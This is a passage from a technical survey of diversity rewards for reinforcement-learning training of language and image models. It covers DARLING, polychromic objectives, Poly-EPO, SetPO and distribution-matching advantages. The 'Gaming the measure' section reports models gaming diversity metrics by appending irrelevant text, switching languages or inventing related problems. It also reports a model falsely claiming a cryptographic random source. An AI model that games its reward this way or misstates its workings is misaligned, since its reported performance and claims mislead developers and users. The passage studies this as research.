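Multiplying quality by diversity, rather than adding them, avoids the need to choose a weight. In DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), Li and colleagues multiply each response's quality by its average distance from the other responses in the group, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose two of four jokes rely on the same pun and the other two are unique. Each of the similar jokes has an average distance of 2/3, and each unique joke has an average distance of 1. If all four are equally funny, each unique joke gets 1.5 times the reward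 of each similar one.

The distance comes from a classifier that predicts whether two responses say essentially the same thing. Li and colleagues trained it on the human labels collected for NoveltyBench, and its output matched the human labels on 78% of held-out pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse on the same task, and a large judge model would also have been too slow to run throughout training. Mathematics required a separate classifier, which predicts whether two solutions use different strategies. Its labels came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so its 89% accuracy measures agreement with another model.

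Because DARLING trains each response on its own product, the mixture settles where every answer still in use receives the same average score. For an answer c with reward r_c and share p_c, that score is roughly r_c(1 − p_c), which falls as the answer becomes more common. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8 would settle at shares of about 56% and 44%. The ordinary KL-regularised objective at β = 0.001 would nearly eliminate the second answer if both started with equal shares.

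When quality is multiplied by distance, the ranking of responses depends on where the quality score has its zero point. Compare a response with quality 1 and distance 1 to one with quality 2 and distance 2/3. Their products are 1 and about 1.33. Adding 10 to both quality scores changes the products to 11 and 8, which reverses the order. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so the reward model predicts the same human choices with or without the added 10. If quality and distance were added instead, the shift would not change the order. If the quality score is negative, a larger distance lowers the product.

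Li and colleagues compared the product with a sum, for which they first rescaled quality and distance to the same mean and spread. The table shows their results alongside the earlier GRPO figures for the same Llama models. GPT-4o judged quality, and the figures for distinct answers again come from NoveltyBench.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
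|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| 8B, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| 8B, sum | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| 8B, product (DARLING) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| 70B, product (DARLING) | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

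The product and the sum perform about equally well, so the main reason to multiply is convenience. Both restore the variety that GRPO removed.

Much of DARLING's gain in quality comes from a separate change. It drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that turns tiny, noisy differences between similar scores into large advantages. That change alone accounts for more than half of the 8B model's improvement over GRPO on AlpacaEval and almost all of it on ArenaHard. It does not explain the gain in variety, since GRPO without the division still produced only 2.28 distinct answers. But the two changes work together, since the product reached only 3.35 distinct answers with the division left in.

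The variety score could also be inflated, because the classifier used in NoveltyBench was trained on the same human labels as the one that supplied the training reward. A model that exploits errors common to both would look more varied than it is.

The mathematics results avoid this problem because a program checks the final answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With DARLING instead of GRPO, the smaller model's average pass@1 rose from 23.4% to 26.9%, and its average pass@128 rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. The larger model's average pass@128 rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues advertise a pass@1 gain of 1.9 points for the larger model, but their detailed results give an average gain of 3.9. Three of the four test sets contain only 30 problems each, so one problem changes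 pass@128 on any of those sets by 3.3 points. DARLING still scored higher than GRPO on every set at both k = 1 and k = 128, for both models.

### Scoring the group as a unit

DARLING gives no reward to a wrong answer, however unusual it is. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards every member of a successful and varied group, including those that failed. Its objective is the group's average reward multiplied by the group's diversity, with both factors between 0 and 1.

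They optimise it with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that also limits the size of each update. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight attempts from the same state of the task.
2. Form several sets of four from them, and score each set with the objective.
3. Subtract the average score of the sets.
4. Use the result as the advantage for every attempt in the set.

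Training therefore makes a failed attempt more likely if it belongs to a set with an above-average score. The algorithm repeats this at selected intermediate states, so it works only on tasks that the program can reset to those states.

Most of the 2025 experiments took place in BabyAI and MiniGrid, simulated worlds of rooms and locked doors in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". None involved chatbots. The diversity measure was the number of distinct sets of rooms visited across four attempts, divided by four, or zero if all four attempts visited the same rooms. Hamid and colleagues trained and tested on 50 fixed layouts.

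The success rate for going to an object was 34.2% before this training, 46.2% with PPO, 73.0% with REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm) and 80.2% with the polychromic method. For picking up an object, the rates were 21.4%, 33.4%, 39.8% and 63.2%, in the same order. The polychromic method had at most a small lead on the other tasks, and REINFORCE with a bonus for rarely tried actions did slightly better on two of the five.

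The benefit was clearer when the agents made repeated attempts. With the polychromic method, the share of layouts solved at least once kept rising until about 80 attempts, while the ordinary methods levelled off at around 20 attempts. Agents trained with the polychromic method also did better when they started in a different room, succeeding 60.6% of the time on the first task, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO.

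In another experiment, a model had to find triangles in graphs it had learned during training. When trained with the polychromic method, it found more distinct triangles than with PPO, and more that were absent from the pretraining data, but slightly fewer of its outputs were valid. Since the method differs from PPO both in its objective and in how it collects attempts, these comparisons do not show how much the objective contributed by itself.

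### When a worse policy gets a higher score

GX-Chen and colleagues object that diversity bonuses can rank one policy above another that has a higher average reward. This is easy to check for the polychromic objective.

Suppose A is the only correct answer, with reward 1, and C is a wrong answer with reward 0. Each group has two answers, and the distance between them is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A policy that always answers A has an average reward of 1 but a diversity of 0, so it scores 0. If the policy chooses A and C with equal probability, half its groups contain one of each. Those groups have an average reward of 1/2 and a diversity of 1, so they score 1/2 · 1 = 1/2. The other groups have a diversity of 0 and score 0, so the expected score is 0.25.

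The problem remains even when identical responses have nonzero diversity, for example when diversity is the number of distinct clusters divided by the group size. In groups of four, always answering A then scores 1 · 1/4 = 0.25. A policy that answers A with probability p scores p/2 − p⁴/4, which is about 0.296 at p = 3/4. The last column of the table uses the measure from the grid-world experiments, which sets the diversity of identical attempts to zero.

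| Policy | Average reward | Groups of two, pairwise distance | Groups of four, distinct share | Groups of four, distinct share with zero for identical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| A three quarters of the time | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.296 | 0.217 |
| A half the time | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.219 |
| Probability of A that scores highest | | 50% | 79% | 63% |

When there is only one right answer, the highest-scoring policy includes wrong answers under all three measures. If there is a second right answer B, an even mixture of A and B in groups of two scores 0.5, the highest possible value, so the highest-scoring policy makes no errors. The ranking of other policies is still distorted, because always answering A scores 0 while an even mixture of A and the wrong answer C scores 0.25. In groups of four with the grid-world measure, the highest-scoring policy is wrong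 about 10% of the time even with two right answers.

The objection applies less to DARLING. Its average product has the same ranking problem, because with one right answer the average is p(1 − p), which is again highest when p is 0.5. But DARLING trains each response on its own product, so the updates do not follow that average. In any group that contains both answers, A gets a positive reward and C gets zero, so training favours A. This protection depends on wrong answers scoring exactly zero. With a reward model, a mediocre response with quality 0.6 and distance 1 gets a higher reward than an excellent one with quality 1 and distance 0.5.

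GX-Chen and colleagues accept that a product for each response can have an optimum at or near the highest average reward, but they criticise how it ranks policies below that optimum. They say the group-level product also fails at the optimum. They propose ROSA, which replaces the diversity measure with a distribution over reward functions.

Hamid and colleagues present much the same property as an advantage. They prove that once a successful action becomes probable enough, their objective stops favouring groups that contain only that action, and they show that it can favour mixed groups in which some actions fail. They argue that this helps exploration. In a long task with a reward only at the end, an attempt that enters a new room and fails may be a step towards a solution the policy has never found, but ordinary training would make that attempt less likely.

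The grid-world results fit this argument, since the polychromic agents succeeded more often both on average and over many attempts. But no experiment compared the method with a version that withholds the reward from failed attempts. The argument also applies to training rather than to the finished model, because a user who asks a question with one right answer gains nothing from a wrong but original reply.

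The objection therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. A mathematics problem with one final answer may have several correct solutions, and if the measure counts different methods as distinct, a policy can earn the diversity reward without making mistakes. The reward is most likely to encourage mistakes when a prompt has fewer good answers than the group has members.

### Gaming the measure

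A model can also raise its diversity score without becoming more varied in any useful way. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced their classifier with a measure that defined a response's distance as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other member of the group. In mathematics, the model learned to add comments after its final answer about the problem's difficulty and what it had learned, or to switch to another language. One solution ended with a prediction of how hard the question would be in a contest. Pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% of plain GRPO.

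On chat prompts, the same measure led to more variety in wording than in ideas. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 95.6%, close to DARLING's 96.0%, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49.

Embeddings did not prevent the problem. When Chen and colleagues rewarded GSM8K solutions only for a correct final answer, the DQO model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated material. After correctly counting a girl's coins, for example, it started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between response and prompt, so that irrelevant text would count for less. The model began adding material that resembled the prompt instead. After totaling a man's lunch breaks, it invented a problem about the same man's dog.

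In both cases the program that checked correctness ignored everything after the answer, while the diversity measure covered the whole text, so adding text after the answer could raise measured diversity without affecting the correctness score. Chen and colleagues stopped the behaviour by using a reward model that scores the entire response, but acknowledge that this limits the method where developers rely on checking final answers. DARLING's mathematics classifier offers another remedy because it compares solution strategies, which unrelated text at the end should not change.

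A learned classifier can still reward differences that a user would not value. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70B Llama model answered 53 all four times. After DARLING training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of these replies also claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model does not use to write its text. Li and colleagues describe the varied explanations around repeated answers as meaningful variation, but that is hard to accept when the request is for a random number. The examples do not show whether the diversity reward or the quality reward encouraged the false claims.

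### Image models

Many image generators need added randomness before a reward can compare the members of a group. They use flow matching, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) explains that these steps are normally deterministic, which limits the differences between candidates and leaves reinforcement learning with too little to explore. Flow-GRPO, the first successful use of GRPO for such models, adds fresh noise at each step, so that pictures for the same prompt can diverge along the way and the algorithm can calculate how probable each step was.

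That noise makes exploration possible, but it does not reward variety. The usual reward scores each finished picture alone, for example on its appearance or its match to the prompt. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their prompts. A model could score that high while drawing every software engineer as a man. The survey treats the loss of diversity as a research problem separate from the design of quality rewards.

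Multi-GRPO, one of the methods in the survey, suggests how a developer could add a diversity reward. It computes a separate advantage for each of several rewards, such as appearance, agreement with the text and safety, and then takes a weighted sum:

Aᵢ = w₁Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ + w₂Aᵢ⁽²⁾ + … + w_K Aᵢ⁽ᴷ⁾.

Each picture's distance from the rest of its group could be one of these rewards. Scaling each reward separately would keep one with large numbers from outweighing the others, but it would also bring back the division by the standard deviation that reduced variety in DARLING. If all the pictures in a group were almost equally distant from one another, that division would turn meaningless differences into strong training signals.

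Choosing a distance may be harder for pictures than for text. Liu and colleagues warn that visual reward models are especially easy to exploit, with scores rising while the pictures get worse. A distance based on general image embeddings could likewise increase when the background, lighting or camera angle varies, even if every picture shows the same kind of person.

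## How is a group's reward shared among its responses?

A diversity measure gives one score for a whole group, but GRPO needs a separate advantage for each response. If every response receives the group's score as its reward, all the advantages are zero. For example, in a group of four that scores 0.5, each response's reward is 0.5 and so is the average that GRPO subtracts. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the group's score as a bonus to individual rewards also has no effect, however large its weight, because subtracting the average removes it.

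GRPO compares the members of a group only with each other. To learn from a group score, training has to compare it with the scores of other groups, or with the score the same group would get without one of its members.

### The gradient of a group score

Let f(G) be the score of a group of n responses to prompt x, and J its expected value when the policy π samples all n independently. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. As in mDPO, the logarithm of the group's probability is a sum over its members, so

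∇J = E[ f(G) · (∇log π(y₁|x) + … + ∇log π(yₙ|x)) ].

Each term ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make yᵢ more probable. Its average over responses sampled from the policy is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Subtracting a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled group therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good choice of b reduces its noise:

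∇J = E[ (f(G) − b) · (∇log π(y₁|x) + … + ∇log π(yₙ|x)) ].

Every member of the group gets the same factor, f(G) − b. Hamid and colleagues call this set reinforcement learning. GRPO's group average cannot serve as b because it equals f(G) here, which would make the factor zero.

A shared factor still favours some responses over others, but only across many groups. Suppose a model answers "7" with probability 0.8 and "3" with probability 0.2, and a pair scores 1 if its digits differ and 0 if they match. The average score is 0.32. A response of "7" receives 0.2 on average, and a response of "3" receives 0.8. Subtracting the overall average gives expected advantages of −0.12 for "7" and +0.48 for "3". A single pair {7, 3} gives both digits the same advantage, but training favours "3" because most sevens come in pairs {7, 7}, which score below average.

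Hamid and colleagues reserve the term for a score f that no fixed reward for single responses can replace. This means that no reward g(x, y) that stays the same as the policy changes has the same expected value as f for every policy. The average quality of a group does not qualify, since training on it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The score for different digits qualifies because its expected value is not linear in the model's probabilities. If the model answers "7" with probability p and "3" otherwise, the expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but 0.5 at p = 0.5. The expected value of a fixed reward for each digit would be a straight line in p, so it could not match all three values. If f ignores the order of the members and the policy can be any distribution, the condition excludes exactly the additive signals, such as the average of separate scores in mDPO.

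### Scoring many subsets of one sample

Using this gradient directly takes many attempts, because every prompt needs several complete groups. The polychromic algorithm needs fewer because it forms several sets of four from eight attempts. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. It samples N responses, where N is larger than the group size n, and scores every subset of n responses or a random selection of these subsets. The result for a subset is its score minus the average score of all the subsets. A response's advantage is the average result of the subsets that contain it.

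In the main experiments, N is 8 and n is 4, so only eight generated responses form 70 subsets, and each response appears in 35 of them.

In the group AAAB, A and B are two kinds of answer, and a pair scores 1 if its members differ and 0 if they match. Three of the six pairs are AA and three are AB, so the average score is 1/2. Each A belongs to two AA pairs and one AB pair, which average 1/3, so its advantage is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. B belongs to the three AB pairs, which average 1, so its advantage is +1/2.

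Orney and colleagues prove that these advantages give an unbiased estimate of ∇J, up to a constant factor. If the algorithm uses every subset, the factor is N/n − 1. The N/n comes from the subsets that contain each response. The −1 comes from the baseline, because some of the subsets it averages also contain the response. With eight responses and subsets of four, the factor is 1. With N = n there is only one subset, so the factor is zero and the original problem returns.

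Poly-EPO uses the polychromic objective, which multiplies a subset's average reward by its diversity. A language model groups all eight responses by reasoning strategy in a single call. The diversity of each four-response subset is the number of distinct strategies in it divided by four, so scoring the 70 subsets takes only simple arithmetic.

Suppose, for example, that seven responses solve a problem correctly by the same method, and one tries another method and fails. A subset of four responses without the failed one has an average reward of 1 and a diversity of 1/4, so it scores 0.25. A subset of four that includes it has an average reward of 3/4 and a diversity of 2/4, so it scores 0.375. The failed response therefore gets an advantage of +0.063, and each correct one gets −0.009. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would instead give the failed response −0.875 and each correct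 one +0.125.

Orney and colleagues intend this kind of result, which they call optimistic exploration. They contrast it with a reward that adds a diversity bonus to each response. If the model's success rate is p and the bonus has weight λ, that reward encourages a wrong response only if its bonus exceeds the average bonus by at least p/λ, a threshold that rises as the model improves. Poly-EPO can still encourage wrong responses when the model is usually right, but the polychromic objective always risks favouring wrong answers.

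The risk is greatest if the model can earn credit for diversity with nonsense. The researchers saw it guess final answers without reasoning and write unintelligible text. They now instruct the judge to put such responses in a separate category that does not count towards diversity. A different arithmetic mistake does not count as a new strategy either.

### Crediting each response directly

Other methods calculate each response's contribution to the full group, without using subsets. One simple credit is Dᵢ, the average distance between response i and the other members. DARLING multiplies Dᵢ by the response's quality. In the group AAAB, if the distance is 0 between copies and 1 otherwise, Dᵢ is 1/3 for each A and 1 for B.

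A response can also be rewarded by its leave-one-out change, which is the group's diversity with the response minus its diversity without it. The mean pairwise distance of AAAB is 0.5. Removing one A leaves AAB, with a mean distance of 2/3, so the change for each A is −1/6. Removing B leaves AAA, with a mean distance of 0, so the change for B is +1/2.

Fu and colleagues show that these two credits are closely related. For a group of n responses with mean pairwise distance D(G),

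D(G) − D(G without i) = 2/(n − 2) · (Dᵢ − D(G)).

The credits Dᵢ average to D(G), so subtracting the group average leaves two sets of numbers that differ only by the factor 2/(n − 2). Dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. In a group of four the factor is 1, so subtracting the average of 0.5 turns 1/3 and 1 into −1/6 and +1/2.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the leave-one-out change to a different diversity score. It computes mᵢ, the average similarity between response i and the others, and defines the group's diversity as the average of −log(1 + mᵢ). It then multiplies each response's leave-one-out change by a weight λ and adds the result to that response's GRPO advantage. When the responses are all correct or all wrong, this term is the only training signal.

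The researchers prove that a response's contribution always falls as the response becomes more similar to any other member of the group. They contrast their score with pairwise separation, but their score also depends only on pairwise similarities. Replacing −log(1 + m) with −m would turn SetPO's credit into the leave-one-out change in mean distance. Because of the logarithm, a small increase in similarity lowers the credit of an unusual response more than that of a response that already has many close neighbours.

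A different approach splits the credit for a correct answer equally among the responses that give it. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, use it to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit. Several diagnoses can be correct at once, and each response names one. If c responses in the group name the same correct diagnosis, each earns 1/c, and a response that names a wrong diagnosis earns nothing. The group's total reward is therefore the number of distinct correct diagnoses it names.

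The table compares the credits in two groups of correct answers, with similarity set to 1 between copies and 0 otherwise.

| Credit | Each A in AAAB | B in AAAB | Each A in AABC | B or C in AABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the others | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out change in mean distance | −0.167 | +0.5 | −0.167 | +0.167 |
| SetPO's leave-one-out change | −0.113 | +0.310 | −0.144 | +0.126 |
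| Credit split among copies | 0.333 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Splitting gives the same credits as mean distance for the group AAAB but not for AABC. It also differs from leave-one-out credit, which measures how much the number of distinct correct answers changes when a response is removed. Removing one of three correct As does not change that number, so each A would earn zero, the same as a wrong answer. With splitting, each A still earns 1/3, so training still reinforces a repeated correct answer over a wrong one.

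Dividing by the standard deviation hides many of these differences. In AAAB, every credit in the table becomes −0.58 for each A and +1.73 for B, because any group with three equal low values and one higher value gives those numbers, even if B differs only slightly from the As. DARLING reduced this problem by dropping the division. SetPO adds its diversity term without standardising it, so small differences stay small.

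### Are leave-one-out baselines ruled out?

The developers of set reinforcement learning reject leave-one-out baselines. Hamid and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Tang and colleagues, which gives each response i its own advantage by subtracting the score of the group without i from the score of the full group. Orney and colleagues say that this breaks the shared credit, and *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) describes such estimators as "strictly precluded".

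As a statement about the expected gradient, this is wrong. Let bᵢ be any baseline that depends only on the members other than i. Because the policy samples the members independently,

E[bᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ|x)] = E[bᵢ] · E[∇log π(yᵢ|x)] = 0.

Subtracting a different bᵢ for each response therefore leaves ∇J unchanged. The proof that Poly-EPO is unbiased applies the same fact to subsets that do not contain the response.

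In fact, Poly-EPO contains a leave-one-out baseline. The average over all subsets mixes those with response i and those without it, so the response's advantage equals

(1 − n/N) · (average score of subsets with i − average score of subsets without i).

The second average depends only on the other responses. If the score is mean pairwise distance and eight responses are scored in subsets of four, each response receives exactly its leave-one-out change, which is the score of all eight responses minus the score of the other seven.

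The objection can therefore only be about how to define set reinforcement learning. A definition that requires all members to share one number in every group excludes leave-one-out methods, but it also excludes Poly-EPO, which gives members different advantages. The baseline also doesn't determine whether failed responses can benefit. Orney and colleagues calculate that when the score is the best reward in the group, a wrong response never has a positive expected advantage, even with a shared signal. Under the polychromic objective, a wrong response can have a positive expected advantage because the group's score rises with diversity.

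The choice of baseline does affect the noise. Suppose a policy answers A three quarters of the time and B otherwise, and the score is mean pairwise distance. The derivative of the expected score with respect to the log odds of A is −0.1875. Eight responses can estimate it in several ways, all correct on average:

| Use of the eight responses | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Two groups of four, each with the other's score as a shared baseline | 0.062 |
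| Two groups of four, with leave-one-out baselines | 0.041 |
| All eight together, with Poly-EPO or leave-one-out | 0.015 |

Here the leave-one-out baseline is less noisy than a shared one, and pooling all eight responses reduces the noise more, but this ranking doesn't hold in every case. A shared baseline equal to the exact average score would give a variance of 0.018 for the two groups, but that average is unknown during training.

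For other scores, Poly-EPO and leave-one-out can also optimize different objectives. For example, the share of distinct strategies depends on group size, so Poly-EPO with subsets of four rewards variety among four responses, while leave-one-out on the full sample rewards variety among eight.

Normalisation and clipping can create further differences. Dividing by a standard deviation computed from the same responses changes each group's weight, so the estimate is no longer exactly proportional to ∇J. Clipping stops pushing a response's probability up or down once it has moved a set amount from its value under the policy that sampled it. If AAAB scores above average, a shared signal raises the probability of all four responses, but a leave-one-out signal lowers that of the As and raises that of B. These updates agree on average over many groups without clipping, but may differ with it because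 the limits apply to different responses. Orney and colleagues did not test a leave-one-out version of their objective, so their experiments do not show how much this matters.

### Mathematics experiments with Poly-EPO

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on Polaris-53k, a collection of mathematics problems. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a bonus for responses in small clusters. Both diversity methods used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. The researchers tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics and science problems, including AIME 2026 and other recent competitions.

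Poly-EPO's advantage grew with the number of attempts, and the researchers report pass@k gains of up to 20%. The untrained base model overtook both GRPO versions at as few as 32 attempts. With majority voting, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as the other methods, even though its votes were less concentrated on one answer.

During training, the average number of distinct strategies among correct responses fell after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed roughly level with the added bonus, and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. The same model counted the strategies and supplied the training signal, so errors in its clusters could have inflated the gain. Pass@k is more independent because it depends on correct answers rather than on those clusters.

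In a smaller test that did not use the judge, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had to find any pair of numbers that satisfied a given equation. Two answers counted as different if either number differed. With GRPO, the model soon converged on a single successful answer. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies across this task and another that asked for different ways to multiply two numbers.

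The comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the group reward, because the GRPO baseline divided each response's loss by that response's length, while Poly-EPO divided it by a fixed maximum length. This difference changes how strongly long responses affect training. The bonus method is the closer comparison for diversity, but it differs from Poly-EPO in two ways. It adds diversity to quality instead of multiplying them, and it rewards individual responses instead of subsets.

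The same method works with other group scores. SPIRAL samples several solutions and has the model write final answers from subsets of them. A subset's score is the average reward of its final answers, so a failed solution earns credit if it helps the model reach a correct one. This requires no diversity measure. In math tests with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SPIRAL performed up to 15% better than GRPO when the model could both sample solutions and combine them.

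### Results with leave-one-out credit

SetPO improved single-attempt accuracy as well as variety. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K with six responses per prompt, and added their diversity term to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO. The table shows average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base method | 1.5B model, without and with SetPO | 7B model, without and with SetPO |
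|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.4% → 46.7% | 47.2% → 52.8% |
| GSPO | 43.2% → 45.2% | 48.4% → 51.1% |
| DAPO | 44.7% → 46.7% | 51.7% → 53.8% |

The gains are consistent, and each figure is an average over five random seeds. However, the paper wrongly lists one gain as 8.2 points. With GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.4% to 21.6%, a gain of 6.2 points.

The researchers also tested variety on Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. When trained with seven responses per prompt, the GRPO model found at least two different correct solutions to 351 problems, and the SetPO model did so for 415. On those problems, the average number of distinct answers was 2.3 with GRPO and 3.5 with SetPO.

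### Diversity in agents

Fu and colleagues applied mean-distance credit to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Their method, TJPO, lets the developer choose which differences count. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one version describes each attempt by how often the agent visited each location. It calculates the distances between these descriptions, standardises each attempt's credit within a group of eight, and adds the result to the advantage. They compared TJPO with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

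With a diversity weight of 0.3, the mean distance between successful attempts rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. When asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the TJPO agent used three routes and also succeeded every time. When the reward was instead for variety in action types, that variety rose from 0.050 to 0.078, but the success rate fell to 86.8%.

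Fu and colleagues also tested a credit that divides the determinant of the full similarity table by the determinant of the table without the attempt being scored. If the three As in AAAB have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to B, each A gets about 0.15 and B gets 1. Mean distance would give each A 0.4, so the determinant penalises near-duplicates more heavily. With this credit, the success rate stayed at 91.6% and diversity still increased when they used action types, but success fell to 87.8% when they used locations.

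Variety helped when the usual route was unavailable. The researchers selected 15 ALFWorld tasks with two verified solutions, then ruled out the locations needed for one of the solutions. When they told the agent to avoid those locations, its success rate was 77.1% with GiGPO and 85.4% with TJPO. When they blocked the locations without that instruction, the rates were 77.9% and 85.4%. Under normal conditions, TJPO did slightly worse than GiGPO, at 97.5% against 99.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the selected tasks all had an alternative solution, so the size of the benefit in ordinary use is uncertain.

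## How can training correct a bias that shows only across many outputs?

Diversity rewards make responses differ, but this does not always correct a collective bias, which is an error in how often the model gives each answer. For example, a model asked to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005 should answer "tails" almost every time. When *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. A diversity reward would push it towards an even split, where it would still answer "heads" 100 times as often as it should.

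Correcting how often a model gives each kind of response requires a target distribution q, which assigns each kind x a probability q(x). Many diversity rewards, like DivPO's preference for rare responses, have no explicit target. For example, the reward in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) depends on how often a story's genre, style or tone occurs in its group.

Arabi and colleagues measured how a model's error changes when training does not use the target distribution. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target's, and ranges from 0 to 1. From this they subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, and called the remainder the excess. They trained the model with a bonus for entropy and a reward for valid answers. After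 training, the median excess rose from 0.477 to 0.663 on a set of common distributions, and the excess rose from 0.483 to 0.730 on the same kinds of distribution with new parameters.

### From a distance to a reward

Their own method starts from maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Let π(x) be the model's probability of answer x. The idea is to find a function f that gives each answer a number, so that the average of f under π differs as much as possible from its average under q. When the possible answers form a finite list and only identical answers count as similar, f must satisfy Σ f(x)² ≤ 1. The best choice is then proportional to π(x) − q(x). This "witness function" is positive for answers that the model gives too often and negative for those it gives too rarely. The squared distance is

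MMD²(π, q) = Σ (π(x) − q(x))².

It is zero only when the model matches the target. To reduce it, training should follow the negative gradient:

−∇MMD² = 2 Σ (q(x) − π(x)) · ∇π(x) = E[ 2(q(x) − π(x)) · ∇log π(x) ].

The second step is to rewrite the sum as an average over the model's own responses. This gives an ordinary policy gradient in which the reward for a response with answer x is 2(q(x) − π(x)).

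The value of π(x) is unknown during training, but the rest of the group supplies an estimate. Let p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) be the share of the other responses that give the same answer as response i. Because the policy samples responses independently, this leave-one-out frequency is correct on average. The witness advantage is

Aᵢ = 2(q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

Suppose a model flips a fair coin four times and produces the group HHHT. For each H, two of the other three responses are also H, so it gets 2(1/2 − 2/3) = −1/3. For the T, none of the other three responses is T, so it gets 2(1/2 − 0) = +1. Training therefore makes heads less likely and tails more likely. The same numbers apply to a group of three male engineers and one female engineer when the target is an even split.

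### The effect of subtracting the group average

In HHHT the average advantage is zero, so subtracting it, as GRPO does, changes nothing. But in HHHH each response gets −1, so subtracting the average leaves every response with an advantage of zero. The group therefore provides no training signal, even though four heads are strong evidence of a skew.

Arabi and colleagues calculate the effect on the expected update for groups of G responses:

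−((G − 1)/G) · ∇MMD² + (1/G) · ∇Σ π(x)².

The second term pushes the model to concentrate on fewer answers. A fair coin is unaffected because its two sides are equally likely, but an uneven target becomes more uneven. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, training settles at 80% A with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight and 70.3% with groups of 64. With groups of two, the frequencies cancel and the advantage depends only on which answer has the higher target probability, so the model learns to always answer A. For larger groups of size G, the shift is at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance, or 0.016 for the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used.

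*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way a response affects the rewards of the others. Suppose each response earns 2q(x) − p̂₋ᵢ(x). The average of this reward is highest exactly when the model matches the target. But an extra H also lowers the reward of every other H in the group, and a response's own reward leaves out this effect. If training ignores it, the 70/30 target leads to a 90/10 split. GRPO makes the error worse because it compares each response with the group average, so lowering the others' rewards improves a response's advantage. The witness advantage avoids this by counting the frequency twice, once for the response itself and once for its effect on the others.

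They tested the prediction on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the target was that country's distribution of answers. The table shows the squared distance to the target on 510 questions outside the training data. The untrained model scored 0.197.

| Training rule | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
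|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the reward 2q(x) − p̂₋ᵢ(x) | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Witness advantage with GRPO's subtraction | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO, averaged over pairs | cannot run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

For this reward, their own method, Team-GRPO, is equivalent to the witness advantage with a baseline that does not depend on the response being scored. With groups of two, GRPO made the model worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. With groups of eight, the witness advantage with GRPO's subtraction did as well as the unbiased methods, so the bias matters mainly to developers who use very small groups to save computation.

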